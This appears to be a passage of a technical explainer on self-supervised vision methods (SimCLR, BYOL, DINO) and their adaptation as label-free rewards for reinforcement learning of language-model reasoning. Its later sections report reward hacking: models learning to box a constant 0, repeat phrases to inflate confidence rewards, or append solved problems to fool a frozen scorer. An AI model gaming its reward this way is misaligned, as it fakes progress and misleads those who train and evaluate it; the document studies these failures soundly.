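# Cross-view invariance from self-supervised vision learning as a reward for language-model reasoning

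## What do SimCLR, BYOL and DINO do, and what would the same idea mean for a language model?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. In computer vision, one family of methods makes two randomly altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to give matching outputs for both. The best-known of these methods are SimCLR, BYOL and DINO, which appeared in 2020 and 2021. The goal is invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

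Since 2025 researchers have tried the idea on language models that solve mathematics problems. These models usually improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards them when their final answer matches the known correct one. The newer methods don't use the known answer and instead reward the model for agreeing with its own answer to a reworded question, with a slowly updated copy of itself, or with a different model. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names all three vision methods as its inspiration. These methods take agreement between views, a training signal for networks that turn images into lists of numbers, and apply it to networks that write out reasoning and then an answer.

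A network that gives the same output for every input makes any two views agree perfectly, but it has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and many of the mechanisms in the vision methods exist to prevent it. A language-model version that has the same goal but lacks those mechanisms may not be protected from collapse.

### One picture, two views

A program starts with a photograph of a dog on a lawn. It cuts out a random rectangle containing the dog's head, stretches it to a standard size and shifts the colours toward blue. It then cuts a second rectangle from the original, with the hind legs and some grass, mirrors it and turns it grey. The two altered pictures are called views, and the alterations are called augmentations. A network turns each view into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the view's representation. Training adjusts the network's weights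 until the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

To match the two views, the network has to discard what the augmentations changed (position, scale, colour) and keep what the views share, ideally the fact that both show a dog. The images don't need a "dog" label, but someone has to choose the augmentations, and that choice determines what the network learns to ignore.

Researchers usually test the trained network with linear evaluation. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations using the labels of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and report the classifier's accuracy on new pictures. Random guessing has an accuracy of 0.1%. If removing part of a method drops accuracy to 0.1% or 0.3%, the likely cause is collapse, although a training run that diverges can produce the same figure.

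### SimCLR: pushing other pictures away

SimCLR comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of $N$ pictures and make two views of each, by random cropping and resizing, colour distortion and blurring. This gives $2N$ views.
2. Pass every view through an encoder $f$, typically the standard image network ResNet-50, to get a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers.
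3. Pass $h$ through a small extra network $g$, the projection head, to get a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
4. Compute a loss from the $z$ vectors and change the weights of $f$ and $g$ to lower it.

After training, $g$ goes in the bin and $f$ is the product. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

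Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. The sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent. Most of the literature, including *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), treats it as a form of InfoNCE.

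The formula amounts to a multiple-choice question about which other view in the batch comes from the same picture as view $i$. The $2(N-1)$ wrong options are the negatives. With a batch of $N = 8{,}192$ pictures, each matching pair has 16,382 negatives.

Because of the negatives, a network that collapses to a constant output has a much higher loss than one that tells pictures apart. If every $z$ is the same vector, every similarity is 1, the fraction equals $1/(2N-1)$, and the loss is $\log(2N-1)$, the same as for a blind guess. That is about 1.95 with four pictures and about 9.70 with 8,192. If the two dog views instead coincide, and the six views of the other three pictures lie at right angles to them, the loss at a temperature of 0.1 is about 0.0003.

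A network can still match views without learning to recognise the objects in them. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, which differ from those of other photographs, so a colour histogram can be enough to find the matching view. Colour distortion prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength from one eighth to full, linear accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. The distortion evidently changes what the network must learn to match views, rather than only adding training data. They also found that no single augmentation was enough to produce good representations, even though the network could then identify the matching view almost perfectly. A high score on the agreement task is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned useful representations.

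A different worry concerns the negatives themselves. A batch of 4,096 ImageNet pictures holds about four from each class, so the loss pushes our dog away from a few others of the same class. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, show why this does little damage. They take a close relative of SimCLR's loss and compare it with a version that uses labels to leave same-class pictures out of the negatives. With $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most

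$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

That is about 2.1 for two classes and 0.007 for a thousand. They also prove that, if the network can place its outputs freely, the best solution of the label-using version puts all pictures of a class at one point and spreads the classes as far apart as possible. So a loss without labels comes close to one whose ideal solution sorts pictures perfectly by class.

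However, the bound in the proof holds for any division of the pictures into equal groups, including a random one, so it cannot explain why the clusters match categories such as dogs and teapots rather than an arbitrary grouping. Something else must determine the grouping, and the augmentations are an obvious candidate.

### BYOL: predicting a slower copy

Because SimCLR needs thousands of negatives, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) asked in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* whether a method could work without them. They started from an experiment with two networks. The first had random weights, and its representations reached 1.4% accuracy in linear evaluation. The second was trained to predict the first one's outputs, and it reached 18.8%. Since the second network was much better than its target, it could become the new target and the process could be repeated.

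BYOL turns this into a continuous process with two networks. The online network has an encoder, a projection head and a further small network $q$, the predictor. The target network has an encoder and a projection head of the same design, but no predictor. The online network processes one view and outputs a prediction $q(z)$; the target network processes the other view and outputs $z'$. The loss is the squared distance between the two after scaling both to length 1:

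$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \overline{q(z)} - \overline{z}' \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(q(z), z')$$

The views then swap places and the two losses add up. Gradient descent changes only the online weights $\theta$. For this purpose the target's output counts as a fixed number, an arrangement known as stop-gradient. The target weights $\xi$ follow separately, as an exponential moving average (EMA) of the online weights:

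$$\xi \leftarrow \tau \xi + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Here $\tau$ is a decay rate, not a temperature. At $\tau = 0.99$, the target network's weights are roughly an average of the online network's weights over the last hundred steps.

This loss does not rule out collapse, since a constant output gives the minimum loss of zero. Grill and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesize why training does not end up there. Training doesn't update the target weights to lower the loss; it only moves them toward the online weights. If the predictor is also always optimal, the remaining loss is the variation in the target's output that the online output cannot explain. Discarding information from the online output can never reduce that loss. A constant online output explains none of the variation, so it is the worst choice available, and the constant solution should be unstable. This explanation depends heavily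 on the assumption that the predictor is optimal.

Their ablations fit it fairly well. In runs of 300 epochs (passes through the training pictures), the decay rate made an enormous difference:

| Base decay rate $\tau$ | What the target is | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the online network itself, at every step | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | a fast-moving average | 68.4 |
| 0.99 | a slower average | 72.5 |
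| 0.999 | a very slow average | 69.8 |
| 1 | the random starting network, never updated | 18.8 |

Learning fails if the target always matches the online network, and the network learns little if the target never changes. Between those extremes, BYOL works across a hundredfold range in the speed of the average. The predictor also matters, since accuracy was only 0.2% with a target network but no predictor. However, Grill and colleagues could remove the target network and still reach 66.5% by giving the predictor a higher learning rate, which suggests that one job of the slow target is to give the predictor time to adapt.

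The predictor and slow target hardly affect accuracy when negatives are present. SimCLR scored 69.4% in this series, and adding either or both gave between 69.1% and 70.9%. Without negatives, removing either one reduced accuracy to chance.

BYOL also depended less on its augmentations. With random crops as the only augmentation, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%, while SimCLR's fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. Grill and colleagues argue that SimCLR's network may learn nothing more once it can tell the pictures in a batch apart, even if only by colour, whereas BYOL's online network predicts the target's output better by keeping any feature that output contains. After the full 1,000 epochs, BYOL reached 74.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

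### Which part prevents the collapse?

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) showed that the slow target, which had seemed essential, can be removed. Its method, SimSiam, sends both views through the same encoder, puts a predictor on one side and applies stop-gradient on the other. It uses no negatives or moving average, and it reached 67.7% accuracy after 100 epochs. Without stop-gradient, the loss fell to its minimum almost immediately, the spread of the outputs shrank to zero, and accuracy was 0.1%.

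Removing the predictor while keeping stop-gradient also gave 0.1%. When each view serves in turn as the target for the other and there is no predictor, stop-gradient halves the gradient but doesn't change its direction, so training still heads for the collapsed solution. Stop-gradient prevents collapse only when combined with something that makes the two sides differ.

It is less clear why the combination works. Chen and He suggest that it makes training alternate between improving the network for fixed targets and updating those targets. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) instead decomposes the gradient and attributes the effect to de-centering, a component that counteracts the outputs' drift toward a common average.

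*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) introduces SwAV, which assigns each view to learned cluster centres and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view's features. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) explains that SwAV avoids collapse by requiring the pictures to spread evenly over the clusters, so they cannot all be assigned to one.

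### DINO: a teacher that outputs probabilities

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which keeps BYOL's slow copy but drops the predictor. The trained network is called the student, and its moving average is called the teacher. Both have the same design, usually a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of small patches. Each outputs $K$ scores, which a softmax turns into a probability distribution over $K$ categories. The categories have no predefined meaning, so training determines what each one represents.

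The student learns to match the teacher's distribution by lowering the cross-entropy

$$H(P_t, P_s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)} \log P_s^{(k)}$$

where $P_t$ comes from one view and $P_s$ from another. The views differ in size. Two of them cover a large part of the picture, and several small ones cover less than half. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones, so the student must produce, from a crop of an ear, the distribution that the teacher produces for most of the dog. Without the small crops, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 67.9%. (These ablations use a simpler test than linear evaluation: each new picture takes the class that prevails among the labelled pictures most similar to it.)

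Probability distributions can collapse in two ways. The teacher may put all its weight on one category for every picture, or spread its weight evenly over all categories for every picture. DINO applies one correction against each:

$$P_t^{(k)} \propto \exp\left(\frac{g_t(x)^{(k)} - c^{(k)}}{\tau_t}\right)$$

Here $g_t(x)^{(k)}$ is the teacher's raw score for category $k$, $c^{(k)}$ is a running average of that score over recent batches, and $\tau_t$ is again a temperature.

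Subtracting $c$ is called centering. If category 7 scores high for every picture, its running average rises to match, and subtracting that average leaves only how each picture differs from it. Centering alone would push the distribution toward an even spread, so DINO also sharpens it with a low teacher temperature. A category that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 12 times as probable at the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04, compared with 2.7 times at the student's temperature of 0.1.

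Caron and colleagues checked this balance by switching off each correction in turn. In both cases the divergence between teacher and student went to zero, a sign that the output had become the same for every input. The entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, went to zero without centering, meaning that all the probability was in one category, and to its maximum without sharpening, meaning that the probability was spread evenly across categories.

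They also compared ways of building the teacher:

| Teacher | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the student | 0.1 |
| Student from the previous training step | 0.1 |
| Student from the previous epoch | 66.6 |
| Moving average of the student | 72.8 |

In these results, the teacher's delay matters. A teacher one step behind the student is useless, one a whole epoch behind works, and averaging adds six points. The moving-average teacher was also more accurate than the student throughout training. Caron and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a blend of many past versions of a network tends to beat the latest one. They note that earlier methods with a slow copy had not shown this advantage. Higher accuracy than the student makes a slow copy attractive as a source of labels.

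In the ablations, no single part is indispensable to every method. BYOL as designed fails without its predictor, while DINO does slightly worse with one (71.8% instead of 72.8%). SimSiam works without a moving average, but DINO scores 0.1% without one unless SwAV's even split replaces centering. The parts of each method work in combination, so copying just one of them does not guarantee success.

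### The line since then

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scales this recipe up to a network of 6.7 billion parameters, about 80 times the size of the largest vision transformer in the original DINO experiments. The training data included 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. The method keeps the two large crops, eight small ones and moving-average teacher, but replaces centering with SwAV's balancing procedure. It also adds loss terms for individual patches and for spreading the outputs within a batch.

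Long training exposed a subtler failure than collapse. After about 200,000 steps, classification accuracy kept rising, but accuracy fell on segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image. The model's description of the whole image was improving at the expense of its descriptions of the patches. Siméoni and colleagues addressed this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities among an image's patches close to the pattern in an earlier version of the teacher.

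By autumn 2026 others were using Gram anchoring and trying to beat it. *HERO* (2026) applies it to an encoder for images of cancer tissue, and *UltraBench 2* (2026) includes DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline for ultrasound. *CODI* (2026) reports a different distillation loss that beats Gram anchoring on segmentation by 1.2 points when both start from the same small DINOv2 model. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that matching similarities within one view does not directly enforce consistency between views, and argues for measuring similarity structure within a view and consistency between views separately.

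### The language-model side

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Given a question $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling one token after another produces a response $y$. A complete response, including the reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout. Because tokens are sampled, rollouts for the same question may differ in their reasoning and final answers.

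Suppose the question is how fast a train travels if it covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, $\mathrm{ans}(y)$, and ignores the reasoning before it. It then compares this answer with the correct one, $a = 72$:

$$r(a, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) \text{ matches } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the ground-truth reward. It is crude, because a rollout that reaches 72 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reasons well, but a model cannot raise it just by making its answers agree with each other.

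Turning rewards into changes of weights is the job of an algorithm such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that network by sampling a group of $G$ rollouts for each question and grading them on a curve. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

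$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, this number depends entirely on how a response compares with its peers for the same prompt. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The policy then changes so as to increase the average, over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, of

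$$J_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it is more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference model, often the model before this training.

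Say that six of the eight rollouts end in 72 and two end in 75. The mean reward is 0.75. The standard deviation, taken over the group as a whole population, is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx +0.58$ and each unrewarded one gets $-0.75/0.433 \approx -1.73$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +0.54 and −1.62.) The eight advantages add up to zero. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the group earns the reward, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$:

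| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no such rollout |

A rollout that is the only one to succeed or the only one to fail therefore gets the strongest update. When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations use a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of GRPO. The question then contributes no update except through the penalty term.

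Even with reliable rewards, this kind of training may change a model less than its benchmark scores suggest. *DeepSeekMath* sampled many answers per question before and after GRPO, and found that training improved the majority vote but not pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. Training appeared to make the model more consistent in giving correct answers it could already produce. If that is most of what ground-truth rewards achieve, a signal that only picks out the right answer from the model's own samples could work nearly as well.

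In these formulas, only $a$ stands for knowledge from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a pseudo-label and leave the rest of GRPO unchanged. In the version they trace to SimCLR, the pseudo-label for a question is the majority vote among the model's rollouts for a paraphrase. In the version they trace to BYOL and DINO, it is the majority vote among the rollouts of an EMA teacher. They add the second view to stabilize the reward signal, because rewards for self-agreement on a single question tend to collapse.

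SimCLR and its successors compare vectors or distributions, which can match more or less closely, and the gradient flows through the comparison. For a language model, the comparison is between two final answers, which either match or do not. The reward enters GRPO as a plain number, so no gradient reaches the pseudo-label and no separate stop-gradient is needed. Creating the views is harder, however. Grill and colleagues warned in 2020 that applying BYOL to text would require suitable augmentations, and that designing them might take considerable effort and expertise.

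GRPO also has no counterpart to SimCLR's negatives, which raise the loss when the model gives every input the same output. If all eight rollouts for the train question end in the wrong answer, 75, and the pseudo-label from the other view is also 75, every rollout earns the reward and every advantage is zero. The reward then produces no gradient to move the model away from that answer.

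## What goes wrong when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A ground-truth reward needs an answer key, and writing one takes expert time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect answer keys to become harder to get, because few people can supply reliable answers once models match or pass human experts in a field. Questions without answers are plentiful, so in spring 2025 several groups trained models on questions alone, with a reward computed from the model's own outputs.

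These self-rewards use a single view, meaning one wording of the question and one model. They worked surprisingly well at first, but most later failed.

### Three self-rewards

The simplest one replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The model samples $N$ rollouts for a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a], \qquad r(y_i) = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat{a}]$$

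Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced this reward in *TTRL*, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, independently arrived at a version they call SRT. If six of eight rollouts give the train's correct speed, 72 kilometres per hour, the rewards are exactly those the answer key would give, but if six give 75, training reinforces that wrong answer just as strongly.

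The other two rewards ignore the final answer and measure the model's confidence in each token. At position $t$ the model assigns a probability $p_t(j)$ to every token $j$ in its vocabulary $V$. The method RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), rewards low entropy:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{j \in V} p_t(j) \log p_t(j)$$

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty, the average divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform distribution $U$:

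$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(j)\big)$$

Both rise as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. A vocabulary of only two tokens shows how they differ:

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
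| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 |

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, it matters less whether a confidence reward has an upper limit. Negative entropy can't exceed zero and self-certainty has no limit, but with either reward, rollouts almost never tie, and the rescaling turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. The pressure toward more confidence therefore hardly weakens, whereas voting stops producing updates once all rollouts agree.

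### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 hard problems. After training, a single answer was right more often, on average, than the untrained model's majority vote, so the model had done more than memorise its original votes. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the pseudo-labels improving along with the model.

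Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on separate questions and tested it on three contests. Accuracy peaked at about double that of the untrained model. On two of the three training sets, training on the vote matched training on known answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final performance achieved with known answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset. MATH500 is a set of similar test problems, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

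| Reward during training | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Known answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

In mathematics, the vote was almost as good a reward as the answer key, and self-certainty was slightly worse. Self-certainty was the only reward that also improved programming. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* also reports that its entropy reward improved Qwen, Mistral and Llama models.

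Some of these gains have little to do with better mathematics. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty as the reward, but before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive gibberish. In experiments by Zuo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones before training. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and cut its average response to them from 2,339 tokens to 624. Since the model initially did worse on the easiest problems than on the medium ones, rambling probably held it back more than difficulty did.

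*No Free Lunch* (2025) fits this reading. It found that rewards from internal signals help base models (those without instruction training) early in training, sometimes more than rewards based on known answers, but do little for instruction-tuned models. There are exceptions, since Zuo and colleagues found that voting raised the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B from 26.9% to 46.7% on AIME 2024.

### How a vote amplifies an error

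Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. The chance that the right answer wins a vote among nine rollouts is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{9-k} \approx 0.27$$

More votes make it worse:

| Rollouts in the vote | Vote is right if the right answer has probability 0.4 | Vote is right if it has probability 0.6 |
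|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

The right answer can win the vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer. If its probability were 0.4 and the remaining 0.6 were spread over six different mistakes, the vote would usually be right. The vote is more likely to fail when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority may reflect this kind of systematic bias on complex problems. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still described the field as having no formal framework for deciding when to trust majority-vote labels.

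Training then makes the winning answer more likely. He and colleagues calculate how far this would go if training on one fixed vote ran all the way to its optimum. An answer that starts with probability $p$ and wins the vote ends with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of GRPO's distance penalty. Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not it is correct. With $\beta = 1$ and each round starting from the result of the last, a wrong answer goes from 0.6 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. Real runs use a much smaller weight (0.001 for SRT, 0.005 for Intuitor), so on this formula the penalty offers almost no resistance. What slows the process is that each vote leads to only a small gradient step. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the resulting cycle, in which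 a popular wrong answer gains votes round after round.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer tends to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and its probability rises at every step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result. He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

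Voting helps even on a contest as hard as AIME because a wrong pseudo-label can still produce mostly correct rewards. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. They call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 72, two of eight rollouts give 75, and the other six give six different wrong answers. The pseudo-label is 75, which is wrong, but six of the eight rollouts still correctly get a reward of zero.

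The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because when a pseudo-label is wrong, every rollout that earns the reward is wrong too. In the example, GRPO gives each of the two rollouts ending in 75 an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58. Training also makes the answers agree, so the scatter gradually disappears, and once all eight rollouts end in 75, every reward is mistaken.

### Repeated text and a boxed zero

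Growing confidence in each question's favourite answer is harmful, but it doesn't lead to the same answer for every question. That is nevertheless what happens in long runs with a vote. Zhang and colleagues give an example from their *Co-rewarding* experiments. The problem asks for the value of

$$3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \cfrac{1}{3 + \frac{1}{3}}}$$

as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms, and then for $m+n$. The model trained with a vote works out $109/33$, adds the two numbers to get 142, and then puts 0 in the box for the final answer.

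*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. In one rollout, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In another, it derives the maximum speed of a wheel. It gives 0 as the final answer in both, and the vote gives both the full reward of 1.

According to Shafayat and colleagues, this collapse happens because the vote compares rollouts for one question at a time. A model that answers 0 to everything therefore gets as much reward as one that answers everything correctly, and on hard problems the constant answer may be much easier to learn. The proof by He and colleagues does not cover this collapse because it assumes that each question keeps its original majority answer, and 0 was probably not that answer for most questions.

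A collapsed model may stop writing coherent reasoning. In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, it wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same template answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing by keeping the text before that answer coherent.

Confidence rewards fail differently, because they can lead a model to repeat itself. The entropy reward is an average over tokens, so a model can raise it by adding text that is easy to predict. If a model takes a 100-token response with an average entropy of 0.5 and appends 900 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with an entropy of 0.01, the average entropy falls to 0.059. The reward rises although the reasoning is no better. On the fraction problem, the model trained with the entropy reward repeated "Simplify the next fraction" until it reached the length limit, and the model trained with self-certainty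 repeated the word "Understanding".

What goes wrong depends on the reward formula. He et al. also tested a reward equal to the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token can only lower this product, and the model trained with this reward gave answers that were far too short.

Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by testing Qwen3-4B-Base before and after each kind of collapse. All the training was in mathematics. CRUX tests the understanding of short programs, and MMLU-Pro asks multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects:

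| Reward | MATH500 (%) | CRUX (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4 → 2.8 | 53.0 → 52.8 | 51.1 → 50.2 |
| Negative entropy | 76.6 → 2.8 | 50.8 → 31.8 | 50.2 → 28.1 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 → 2.8 | 50.1 → 8.1 | 48.8 → 29.7 |

The three failures look identical on mathematics benchmarks. On non-mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with a vote is almost unharmed, while the other two lose much of their ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting mainly corrupts the boxed final answer, which those benchmarks do not use, whereas repeating text affects every task. If so, the 2.8% under voting is weak evidence about whether the model can still do mathematics, and the collapse could go completely undetected on a benchmark without boxed answers.

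### When collapse comes

When trained on the DAPO question collection, the SRT model of Shafayat and colleagues reached its peak accuracy after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated, while a model trained on known answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the average reward and the distance from the original model both jumped. Each step used 16 questions, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the model had seen the whole collection once.

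He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent this. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty weight and number of rollouts for five self-rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO. Nearly every setting ended in decline. The most stable combination lasted for about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. That is many more questions than SRT lasted for, so tuning may delay the decline considerably even if it doesn't prevent it.

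The choice of model matters at least as much. With a vote on the same data, almost all the rewards were wrong by step 40 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run. This seems to conflict with the claim by He and colleagues that collapse is inevitable, although this model might also have collapsed in a longer run.

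They use the differences as a diagnostic, the Model Collapse Step, which is the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with known answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. They say the test needs no ground-truth labels. But they define a correct reward as one that matches the ground-truth reward, so the measurement apparently requires labels even though the training doesn't.

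Intuitor's reward, self-certainty, also degraded in later runs, although Zhao and colleagues found no sign of collapse when the current model computed it. When a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned within about 100 steps to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. They concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation. The later runs don't support so broad a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues saw self-certainty collapse quickly in every setting they tried. In the comparison by He and colleagues, it degraded too, though it and the vote were the two slowest rewards to do so.

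According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an entropy reward is informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. Even then, the survey warns, continued training may make the model overconfident and cause it to drop the transition words that connect steps of reasoning.

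### Stopping early, training on less, or fixing the labels

Early stopping preserves the gains a model has already made, but it can't extend them, and it requires a few labelled problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 labelled problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so almost any small labelled set would do.

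Training on fewer problems can also prevent collapse. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. With 32 or 128 problems the model remained stable, even though it saw each of the 32 problems 600 times. With 512 or more it collapsed. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems using three random seeds and got the same result each time.

Shafayat et al. had noticed the same stability on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They explain that the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, so the vote gives it nothing more to learn from. A large collection keeps supplying new problems on which the rollouts still disagree, and the model can make them agree on all of these by always giving the same answer. He et al. add that the model trained on 32 problems stayed much closer to its starting point, which suggests local memorisation rather than a general change in behaviour.

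They also trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but accuracy on two contests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, still improved. Correct labels can't explain that gain, so it is more evidence that part of what the model learns from these rewards is general, such as how to finish an answer.

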